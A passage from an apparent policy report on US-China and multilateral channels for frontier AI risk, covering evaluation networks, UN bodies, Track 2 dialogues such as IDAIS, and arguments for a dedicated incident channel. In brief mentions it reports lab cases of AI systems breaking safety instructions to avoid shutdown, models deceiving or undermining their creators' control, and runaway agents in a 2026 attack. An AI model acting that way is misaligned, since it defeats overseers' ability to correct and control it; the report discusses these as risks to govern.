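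The new name describes the work fairly well. In 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first guidance on good practice. The guidance is for outside organisations that test models, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, explains. It covers four steps:

1. Decide what the test is meant to find out, and choose benchmarks to match.
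2. Record the settings and scoring rules, so that others can compare results.
3. Draw out the model's full ability, because a half-hearted attempt can make a capable model look weak.
4. Keep proper logs and fix common errors.

The second and third steps matter a good deal when testing for dangerous abilities. If one institute lets a model search the web and try a task fifty times, while another gives it one attempt with no tools, they could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can help with a cyberattack, even if neither makes a mistake.

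This sharing of methods is the second of a channel's five functions, and the network does it better than any forum that includes China. Sharing has limits even within the network. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive details of tests that involve cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards.

Governments also use the network to pursue their own interests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that the centre would use network discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement.

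In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched its own initiative at a UN technology summit in Geneva, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). If the two efforts develop separately, American and Chinese testers could examine the same model and get results that are hard to compare.

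### The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and reports every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to every government and to companies, researchers and civil society.

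The Assembly set up both bodies by consensus, but the United States later opposed them. When the panel's members were due to be appointed in February 2026, the American representative asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

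China's representative supported the panel and asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In UN usage, this means helping countries gain the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use and govern AI. So the United States objects to the UN bodies, while China supports them mainly for capacity-building rather than frontier safety.

The panel has nevertheless addressed severe risk directly. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), released on 1 July, finds that the gap between fast-improving AI abilities and methods for managing risk may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It finds no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and it describes laboratory cases where AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It is more cautious about biological and chemical attacks by private groups.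 Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise such attacks require, but the panel could not say how large the danger is.

These findings carry some diplomatic weight because the panel includes two experts from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. The report represents a broad consensus among the members, although no member has to endorse every point. But they all serve in a personal capacity, so their agreement doesn't commit any government. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said in a United Nations release (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its abilities increase.

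The panel makes no policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. However, the report describes the existing summits, conferences and networks as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggests a UN platform as one promising home for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. The criticism fits the record of the summits, but the suggestion deserves a little more caution because it comes from a UN body. A full report is due in 2027, and the panel has mentioned shorter briefs before then on topics including the environment, child safety and whether governance tools work.

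The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The United Nations had proposed four themes: the opportunities and wider effects of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Severe risk could come up under the third theme, but it would share that time with questions such as how to make different countries' rules compatible.

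Organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions in the preceding six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. The governments' ranking helps explain the agenda. Most governments at the UN represent countries that build no frontier models, and their pressing concern is whether they will have access to the technology at all.

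The United States took part at a working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. For the EU, Roberto Viola of the European Commission called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

The co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging agreement, summarised in the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments broadly agreed that AI can help development, that persistent divides shape who benefits from it, that human rights and children need protection, and that no country or company can govern AI alone. The list does not include severe risk from frontier models. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, finds that participants said very little in their statements about which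 forum could keep AI development from threatening peace or security. It describes universal access to AI as the theme most likely to produce commitments.

The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has not mandated any sessions after that, although the panel's members serve until February 2029. Officials who attend experts' discussions or work at UN missions may well stay in touch between sessions, but governments would have to renew the Dialogue for it to be a reliable recurring exchange.

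### The World AI Cooperation Organization and the G7

China has also launched its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

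The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Ethiopia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as part of a push to shape global rules outside the UN system. But the agreement pledges to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

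The organisation's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi presented it as a response to calls from the Global South, and at the same conference he promised 5,000 training places over five years. It brings two major powers together, since China and Russia are both members. But its early emphasis is on development and access, and by the time of the signing it had produced nothing specific on frontier risk. It could address frontier risk later, since "safe" is in its mandate, but American developers would still be outside it.

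The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has the opposite gap, since it includes the United States but neither China nor Russia. At their summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, the leaders had a working lunch with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. According to Tanner and colleagues, incident sharing was one of the main AI subjects there, along with supply chains and infrastructure, but they report no incident channel as a result. The leaders' texts did not mention the group's older work on frontier developers, a voluntary code of conduct and a reporting framework known as the Hiroshima process.

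The United States also launched a different kind of group, Pax Silica, in December 2025. It is an alliance to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI, and it had 24 signatories after a meeting in June 2026. Kazakhstan joined at that meeting and signed China's agreement in Shanghai three weeks later, so at least one government saw no need to choose between the two groups. Neither group gives American and Chinese officials a place to discuss what their countries' AI models might do.

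### Other pairs of governments

Formal bilateral cooperation on testing frontier models has mostly been between allies. The American and British AI safety institutes signed the first such partnership in April 2024, promising to share data for evaluations and hold joint exercises in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Singapore signed an agreement with the United Kingdom in November 2024, and Canada followed in June 2025, according to the ITU.

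The ITU's account of bilateral agreements includes only one between rivals, the 2024 statement by the United States and China on nuclear weapons. It includes no dialogue on frontier safety between China and the United Kingdom, the EU or France, or between Russia and either China or the United States. But the account gives examples rather than a full list and stops in mid-2025, so such dialogues could exist without appearing in it.

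Official texts place these governments together in larger forums. China, the United Kingdom, France and the EU all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and China and Russia are founding members of the Shanghai organisation. The United States and Russia have less in common. Both signed the New Delhi text, the UN Dialogue is open to both, and the scientific panel includes a few of their experts, who do not speak for their governments. None of this amounts to a channel between any of the pairs, because two governments can endorse the same declaration without their officials discussing it.

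### Military forums

Governments discuss military AI in separate talks. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported that month that experts have two years to draft a text, but governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

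Even a strong treaty from this process would not cover frontier AI safety, because its rules would apply to armed forces and the weapons they deploy, not to models that the public can use. The process also gives no one a reason to compare tests of new models before release.

The UN's civilian bodies have the opposite restriction. The resolution that created the panel and the Dialogue limits both to the "non-military domain", so the panel left military applications, autonomous weapons, and chemical and biological misuse involving the military out of its report. In an emergency, officials might have to establish whether a foreign army was involved before they knew which of these forums could discuss it.

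## Unofficial dialogues among scientists, former officials and companies

American and Chinese officials held no dialogue on AI between May 2024 and September 2026, but scientists from both countries met three times in that period at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS passes the working test for a dedicated channel because severe risk is its main agenda and a core group of Chinese and Western scientists keeps returning.

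The number of Track 2 dialogues has grown since the Bletchley summit, according to *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025). But several of the better-known ones deal mainly with military AI or the digital economy.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum runs the series and takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement.

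| Meeting | Main subject | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | A shared understanding of the risks | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | A ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
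| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" | Emergency preparedness agreements, safety guarantees for advanced systems, and money for research on safety and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | Mandatory safety tests and monitoring, red lines that others can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | AI-enabled attacks by non-state actors | Joint prevention by governments, with separate priorities for cyberattacks and biology |

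The first statement mentioned red lines in general terms, and the Beijing meeting spelled them out. The Venice meeting then considered how to enforce them, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an announcement by the research group FAR.AI.

According to the signatories, AI systems have since reached at least two of those lines. They wrote in Shanghai that some systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and in London that some frontier systems can carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks. Yet neither the 2024 nuclear statement nor the September 2026 agreement between Washington and Beijing addresses the red lines.

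The London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, was the most recent as of early December. The full text of its statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that groups or individuals with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on the levels of cyber ability at which a model should be tested and its release delayed, and they wanted a legal compact because they thought voluntary promises alone would not be enough. They also proposed giving trusted defenders early access to new models so they could repair software flaws before attackers found them.

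On biology, the signatories asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. They also recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open models, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. They placed particular responsibility for coordination on the United States and China.

These requests are much more specific than those of 2023, and they concern dangers that neither government would want to defend. Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the same concern about non-state actors a month later. He may have read the statement, or he and the scientists may have been reacting independently to the same advances in AI.

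IDAIS participants have had good access to officials in China. In Beijing they presented the red lines to senior officials and company heads, and the organisers say the officials were enthusiastic. They met senior officials again in Shanghai. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news outlet, reports that the city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, met the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and other guests of a large AI conference that week. The organisers describe no comparable meeting with senior American officials, although a group of policymakers joined the scientists in Venice.

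### Brookings and Tsinghua, and other talks

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part, says the dialogue aims to lower the risk of an unintended conflict. He adds that both countries worry about terrorists or criminals using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the dialogue overlaps with frontier safety. But its main subject is military, so it fails the agenda condition of the working test, though it easily meets the other two.

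The non-profit INHR holds another dialogue with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. One session covered the risks of combining AI and biology, although the Chinese partner's field suggests a military focus. Those risks are a frontier safety subject when they concern what a model could help a private group do.

A third series covers the digital economy. The China-U.S. Green Fund and its American partner, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, held the eighth round in Beijing in October 2025, with former officials and people from universities, think tanks and industry. The National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists semiconductors among the subjects. AI risk is not the purpose of the series, though participants may well discuss it.

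### Contact between companies

Staff of American and Chinese developers have met mostly at events that others organised. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had sent staff to two private meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. The large Chinese AI companies did not take part.

IDAIS has included people from both American and Chinese companies. IAPS notes that the signatories of the Beijing statement included the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also show that Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice with Zhipu's chief scientist and in Shanghai with a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. A signature doesn't bind the signatory's employer, and three people signing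 statements at two meetings is far from a working relationship between companies.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that American developers founded to work on safety, also has some contact with the Chinese side. Chris Meserole of the Forum served with Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, on the steering committee of a scientific exchange in Singapore in May 2026, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Both took part as individuals.

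None of these dialogues gives developers a channel for warning one another. Help can still cross the border without one, as it did during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) helped contain OpenAI's runaway agents. Hugging Face could use the model without asking anyone in China, but the model would not have been enough if the defenders had needed information that only a Chinese company held.

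### How unofficial talks could affect governments

Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* sets out how unofficial dialogues might work, but says it does not make a definitive case that they do. It tries to be more exact than the people who run these meetings, who often talk of building trust and finding common ground. Founders Pledge advises donors and has helped to fund several such dialogues, so it has an interest in their success.

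The first way unofficial dialogues can help is by carrying information. When a government can't tell what a rival intends, it may prepare for the worst, and the rival may then see those preparations as a threat. Founders Pledge gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme. According to the defector Ken Alibek, Soviet officials took defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland as a sign of a hidden American weapons programme, and they expanded their own. Better contact between scientists might have corrected the mistake, though officials determined to believe in a secret programme could have dismissed the scientists as part of the deception.

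Information from these dialogues matters only if it reaches people who assess threats. Organisers told Founders Pledge that participants on both sides routinely brief their governments afterwards and that everyone expects this. One participant in US-China talks on AI and biology told the news site DefenseScoop that he assumed someone in the room was collecting intelligence about his side. He didn't mind, because intelligence channels would deliver the message faster. Participants can also learn by observing, for instance, whether the Chinese delegation defers to its safety scientists or ignores them.

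Unofficial experts can also draft solutions. Edelman says that serving officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, while outsiders can develop ideas that a government can disown. The Brookings-Tsinghua group, for example, has worked on a common understanding of terms such as "autonomy", which could keep official negotiators from agreeing to a sentence that each side reads differently.

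The meetings also train people. A specialist who has spent years arguing about AI with Chinese colleagues knows more about their concerns than most new officials do, and may later join or advise the government. This effect is slow and hard to measure.

Finally, unofficial talks can continue when official ones stop. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has continued under three American presidencies. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that meetings between scientists can make the subject less political. Ryan Hass of Brookings says that progress is uneven, and that several meetings seem to achieve nothing before one achieves a lot. He may be right, but a funder could hear the same explanation after every disappointing year, which makes failure hard to recognise.

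Many organisers rely on the simpler idea that people who meet become less prejudiced against each other. A 2006 review of many studies found this effect, but it was modest, with an average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice. Founders Pledge doesn't base its case on this effect, because much of the research comes from settings such as student dormitories, and because governments can have real conflicts of interest without any prejudice.

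The published grants are small by the standards of the AI industry. Founders Pledge made or advised on grants of $100,000 for the Brookings AI dialogue and €115,000 for the INHR session on AI and biology. It also lists $100,000 for a dialogue run by Carnegie China and $200,000 for talks on nuclear risks. Two larger grants, of $2.4 million and $3 million, paid for wider projects in which dialogues with China and Russia were one part. These figures come from one organisation and don't show what the whole field costs.

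Some of the money is spent on travel and hospitality. Founders Pledge defends spending on good hotels, business-class flights and, where culturally appropriate, subsidised drinks, because Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more freely outside them.

### Testing the claim about the nuclear statement

Brookings makes the strongest claim of success for any of these dialogues. Its commentary *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that five years of discussions with Tsinghua laid the groundwork for the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, but it gives no evidence for this.

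A paper from the dialogue that proposed the commitment before November 2024 would show that officials could have known of the idea. Testimony from a negotiator, or a government memo mentioning the paper, would show that they did. Even then, someone would have to show that the two governments were unlikely to have agreed on the sentence without the dialogue. Brookings cites no such paper and quotes no negotiator.

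Other explanations are plausible. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the official meeting in Geneva. The American half of the commitment was already policy, because the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had promised to keep a human "in the loop", so the remaining question is why China agreed. A dialogue with Tsinghua could have helped, since its Chinese participants were able to explain the American position at home over several years. This is a reasonable guess, but the public evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

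The official talks of 2024 are another reason for caution. Hass calls them "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. By then the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been running for about five years. Its members may have given good advice that officials ignored, but in that case the dialogue had little influence on the meeting where it should have been most useful.

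The origins of the September 2026 incident channel are slightly better documented. Xiao Qian, Edelman's counterpart in the dialogue, raised the idea in May. On 3 September she proposed that the governments begin with emergency contact points between the relevant agencies, and three weeks later they agreed to set up a channel. A participant had therefore published the idea before the governments adopted it, but other scholars had proposed much the same thing, and no official has said where the idea came from.

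ITU claims more broadly that statements such as those from Ditchley and Beijing have informed official negotiations, but their influence is hard to find in anything the US and Chinese governments have signed. Even if Brookings is right about the nuclear statement, that success came from a dialogue on military AI.

### Advice to organisers

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a study for IAPS, is the closest thing to a manual for these meetings. It appeared on 31 October 2023, the date of the first IDAIS meeting. Fynn Heide also co-founded the Safe AI Forum.

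The researchers drew on earlier meetings about dangerous technologies, handbooks on Track 2 diplomacy and their own experience of AI governance. Their main precedent was the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957. They also used the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019.

This is a sensible method for a new field, but it can't show which practices cause a dialogue to succeed. The search for past cases was not systematic, the handbooks mostly concern violent conflicts, and the researchers acknowledge that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues themselves. Their advice includes the following:

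- Treat the meeting as a joint search for the truth, with plenty of technical discussion, and not as a negotiation.
- Find funders without a political reputation. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because it took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics saw as sympathetic to communism.
- Let participants repeat what they heard, but not who said it.
- Invite people from other countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers.
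- Provide translators or a glossary, and split into smaller groups when discussion gets stuck.
- Make sure participants know how little influence the others may have over their own institutions.

If a company scientist speaks in favor of caution in April and her employer releases a risky model in May, her Chinese colleagues may conclude that she deceived them. They are less likely to think so if she has told them that she doesn't decide which models the company releases.

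Guest and colleagues also warn that a badly run dialogue could do harm. It might excite participants about powerful AI, spread technical knowledge, or damage the careers of people accused of helping an adversary. President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared such accusations.

IDAIS follows much of this advice. It includes Canadians, Europeans and Singaporeans, refuses money from AI labs and publishes a statement after each meeting. It also publishes the names of signatories, though the study is undecided on whether dialogues should do so. Publishing names lends weight to a statement, but it may keep away people who would speak only in private.

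### What participants cannot do

No one at these meetings can make commitments on behalf of a government. Xiao writes that experts already discuss many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles are political. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts on AI governance for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project focused on Latin America. The respondents trusted researchers and civil society groups more than other participants, but thought both lacked the power to shape results.

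Edelman replies that a Track 2 dialogue should be judged on its ideas rather than its authority. Governments can let outsiders explore a compromise because they can later deny any part in it. This is a good reason to hold the talks, but it doesn't help when a government needs a promise or someone has to act on a warning the same night.

Some Chinese participants are also close to the state, which makes it harder for others to tell their personal views from approved ones. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants, on average, to have close ties to the state, since the Chinese government has more influence over universities and companies than the American government does. Fu Ying, who signed three of the first four IDAIS statements, was a vice foreign minister. Two signatories in Shanghai worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute.

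These close ties to government also make the meetings more useful for sending messages. Founders Pledge argues that a Track 2 dialogue may need some route to officials to be effective. Soviet scientists at Pugwash had closer government ties than the Americans did. Organisers who want participants with access to decision-makers in Beijing will probably have to accept that those participants will be careful about what they say.

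The dialogues also involve a small number of people. At least six people signed all of the first four IDAIS statements, and two of them, Heide and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, come from the organisations behind the series. Of the 14 members of the Singapore steering committee, eight had signed at least one of those statements. Repeated contact builds trust, and a channel needs known counterparts. But when the same people agree for a fifth time, outsiders learn little about what other scientists think, and officials who doubted the group at first have no new reason to listen. Guest and colleagues recommend balancing returning and new participants, but don't say what the balance should be.

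New participants may be getting harder to find. Xiao writes that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. She wants them to be able to meet without fearing for their future travel or their employers' reputations, and suggests doing so online or in third countries. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a Safe AI Forum delegation's visit to Tsinghua in March 2026, which shows that direct exchanges still happen, at least for people the hosts already know.

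## The case for a channel devoted to frontier risk

Unofficial dialogues already deal with severe risk, but their members cannot make commitments on behalf of a government. Supporters of a dedicated channel want officials to meet regularly to discuss these risks. Many of them began making this case, or renewed it, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software, in April 2026.

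### A conversation that had become possible

The day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, called for talks "in which both sides agree that the most extreme risks are real". Singer works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He thought such talks had been impossible in Geneva in 2024, where the two delegations arrived with different aims.

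Since then, in his view, China had begun to invest in safety. The Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. Chinese specialists would therefore have tests and results to discuss at a meeting, although one laboratory's tests don't show what a government thinks.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by Brookings in July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want technical experts from government agencies to meet often and compare how they assess and reduce a short list of risks. The list covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures that could badly damage critical infrastructure. They don't want a negotiation and would be content with understandings like the 2024 nuclear statement, which they think each government accepted for its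 own reasons.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has stressed the risk of losing control of AI. Its Steven Kelly went to Shanghai and Beijing in late April with two colleagues from other organisations. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that they told their hosts that "common cause on those risks is not a concession". They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue. People who attend such meetings are probably more open to the idea than the average official, so the visitors' impression is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

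On the Chinese side, Xiao calls sustained dialogue "a strategic necessity", but her agenda is wider than the American ones. She would include child protection, jobs and education, because these may be the least sensitive subjects and the easiest ones on which to show goodwill. A forum that spent most of its time on them would be useful, but it would not be a channel devoted to frontier risk.

Some former American officials value the talks for what they reveal about China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said that talking is how "we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. She also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

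Chu's argument may persuade Americans who doubt that China will ever keep a promise, since it doesn't depend on one. It would work less well in Beijing, because an official who reads that the other side hopes to learn about China's weaknesses has a good reason to say less.

### What Claude Mythos changed

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its model Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic helped selected organisations protect their systems through a scheme called Project Glasswing. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, by July the scheme had 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. They call the announcement the turning point in the movement to restart official talks.

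Before Mythos, people who warned of severe harm relied heavily on forecasts and laboratory tests. Now they could point to a model that its own developer thought too dangerous to release. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) lists several people who called for US-China cooperation that spring. David Meale, a former deputy head of the US embassy in Beijing, wanted AI governance to be "a defining issue for the summit". The scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang said the right response to Mythos was to put AI risk at the top of the agenda.

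The Trump administration also changed its approach at home. In June it issued an executive order under which AI companies would work with the government on managing risk. It restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable, a version with safeguards, though it later lifted the restriction on Fable. These steps weakened an obvious objection to talks, that Washington would be asking Beijing about precautions it did not take itself.

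Mythos probably changed opinion more in Washington than in Beijing. Prominent Chinese figures had been calling for talks since January, while the Trump administration had shown little interest before Bessent cited Mythos in May. Chow reports that high-level concern rose in both countries.

The announcement also created a grievance, because Chinese institutions could not use the model to find flaws in their own systems. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, called such access "politically radioactive" in the United States. Chinese officials would therefore be discussing a danger without being able to examine its best-known example.

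At first the debate was mostly about criminals and other non-state actors obtaining such a model. The July attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's disclosure of a similar incident that month, drew more attention to loss of control. Before the September talks, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, urged the two governments to discuss slowing AI development. It cited an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support international efforts to control the pace. This is a much larger request than MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal to exchange methods.

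### Harm that crosses borders

Supporters most often argue that a dangerous model threatens both countries wherever its developer is based. A criminal can download an open Chinese model in Europe and use it against an American bank. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Damage can also spread through trade. Yang and Zhang argue that a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing would hurt the world economy about as much as the COVID pandemic did.

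The Center for American Progress guesses that the Chinese Communist Party probably worries less about Chinese developers, which the party believes it has under control, than about an American company releasing a model too quickly under pressure from investors. If that is right, Beijing also has a selfish reason to want to know how American companies test their models.

Most of these examples are hypothetical, but software and pathogens can both cross borders, so each government has a stake in the other's precautions. Each could still remove much of the danger by regulating its own developers, so this shared stake does not by itself show that they need a channel. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, supports a dialogue but expects the two countries to make the most important decisions at home, out of national self-interest.

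Governments can also share some knowledge without meeting. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest research on keeping AI under control. It adds that the United States might want to publish even if China did not, because Chinese developers could then build the techniques into open models that people everywhere use. A channel is more useful for information that is too sensitive or too urgent to publish, such as news that a model has escaped and may be attacking the other country's networks.

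### Keeping safety apart from trade

Supporters also fear that safety will be neglected whenever it shares an agenda with tariffs and chips. Trade disputes have deadlines and companies on both sides lobby over them, while negotiators can postpone a discussion of bioweapon tests without objection. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the talks must stay insulated from the wider economic contest.

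Even if safety stayed on the agenda, negotiators could trade it for other concessions. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease export controls and Beijing would promise stronger precautions. Sheehan argues that such a deal might fail even if both sides honoured it, because the safety problem keeps changing and a government that adopted precautions as a half-hearted concession would be unlikely to keep working on it. He thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want to discuss only export controls.

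MacCarthy and Schonander apply the same rule to their own side. They don't want Washington to use the dialogue to press China to give up open models, since Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. Before the September talks, the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian similarly asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition.

The evidence for this argument is mixed. The Geneva meeting was about AI alone, but export controls came up anyway, so a separate meeting doesn't keep trade out if one side comes to discuss it. The September 2026 agreement, by contrast, came out of trade talks.

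Trade talks may therefore be a good place to agree that a channel should exist, but they are poorly suited to the channel's work. For example, officials would need many hours with technical specialists to define a serious incident, and a round of tariff negotiations is unlikely to allow that much time.

### Contacts before a crisis

In an emergency, officials have little time to find the right person in the other government and decide whether to believe them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Time would be especially short in the case that worries Xiao, where a government must decide whether a malfunction in a rival's AI system is a deliberate attack.

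An older case shows the danger of having no direct contact. In 1950 China sent indirect warnings that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. Washington did not ask Beijing whether to take them seriously. War on the Rocks, an American publication on military affairs, calls the results calamitous. A direct line would have let American officials ask Beijing about the warnings, though it might not have changed their decision.

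In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren examine dialogues that the two governments have sustained, including regular talks on military safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in attending. This is an argument for a dedicated channel over a broad one. But a dialogue that lasts for years in calm periods can still fail in a crisis. According to War on the Rocks, Beijing has rarely used its crisis lines with Washington in real crises, whereas Washington and Moscow used theirs dozens of times during the Cold War.

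### Racing on a mistaken belief

The remaining argument is that each side races partly because it thinks the other will not slow down. Without information about the other country's precautions, Sheehan writes, leaders on both sides "will understandably assume the worst". Bessent expressed such a belief on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls this thinking one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries.

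A simple game shows when better information would help. Suppose each side must choose whether to be careful with its most advanced models or to rush, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives invented payoffs for one side, and the game is the same for the other.

| | The rival is careful | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This side is careful | 4 | 0 |
| This side rushes | 3 | 2 |

Both sides do best when both are careful. Each does worst when it alone is careful, because it falls behind and still faces the risk from the other's models.

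Let *p* be the probability one side assigns to its rival being careful. Being careful has an expected payoff of 4*p*. Rushing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals 2 + *p*. Being careful is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be greater than 2/3.

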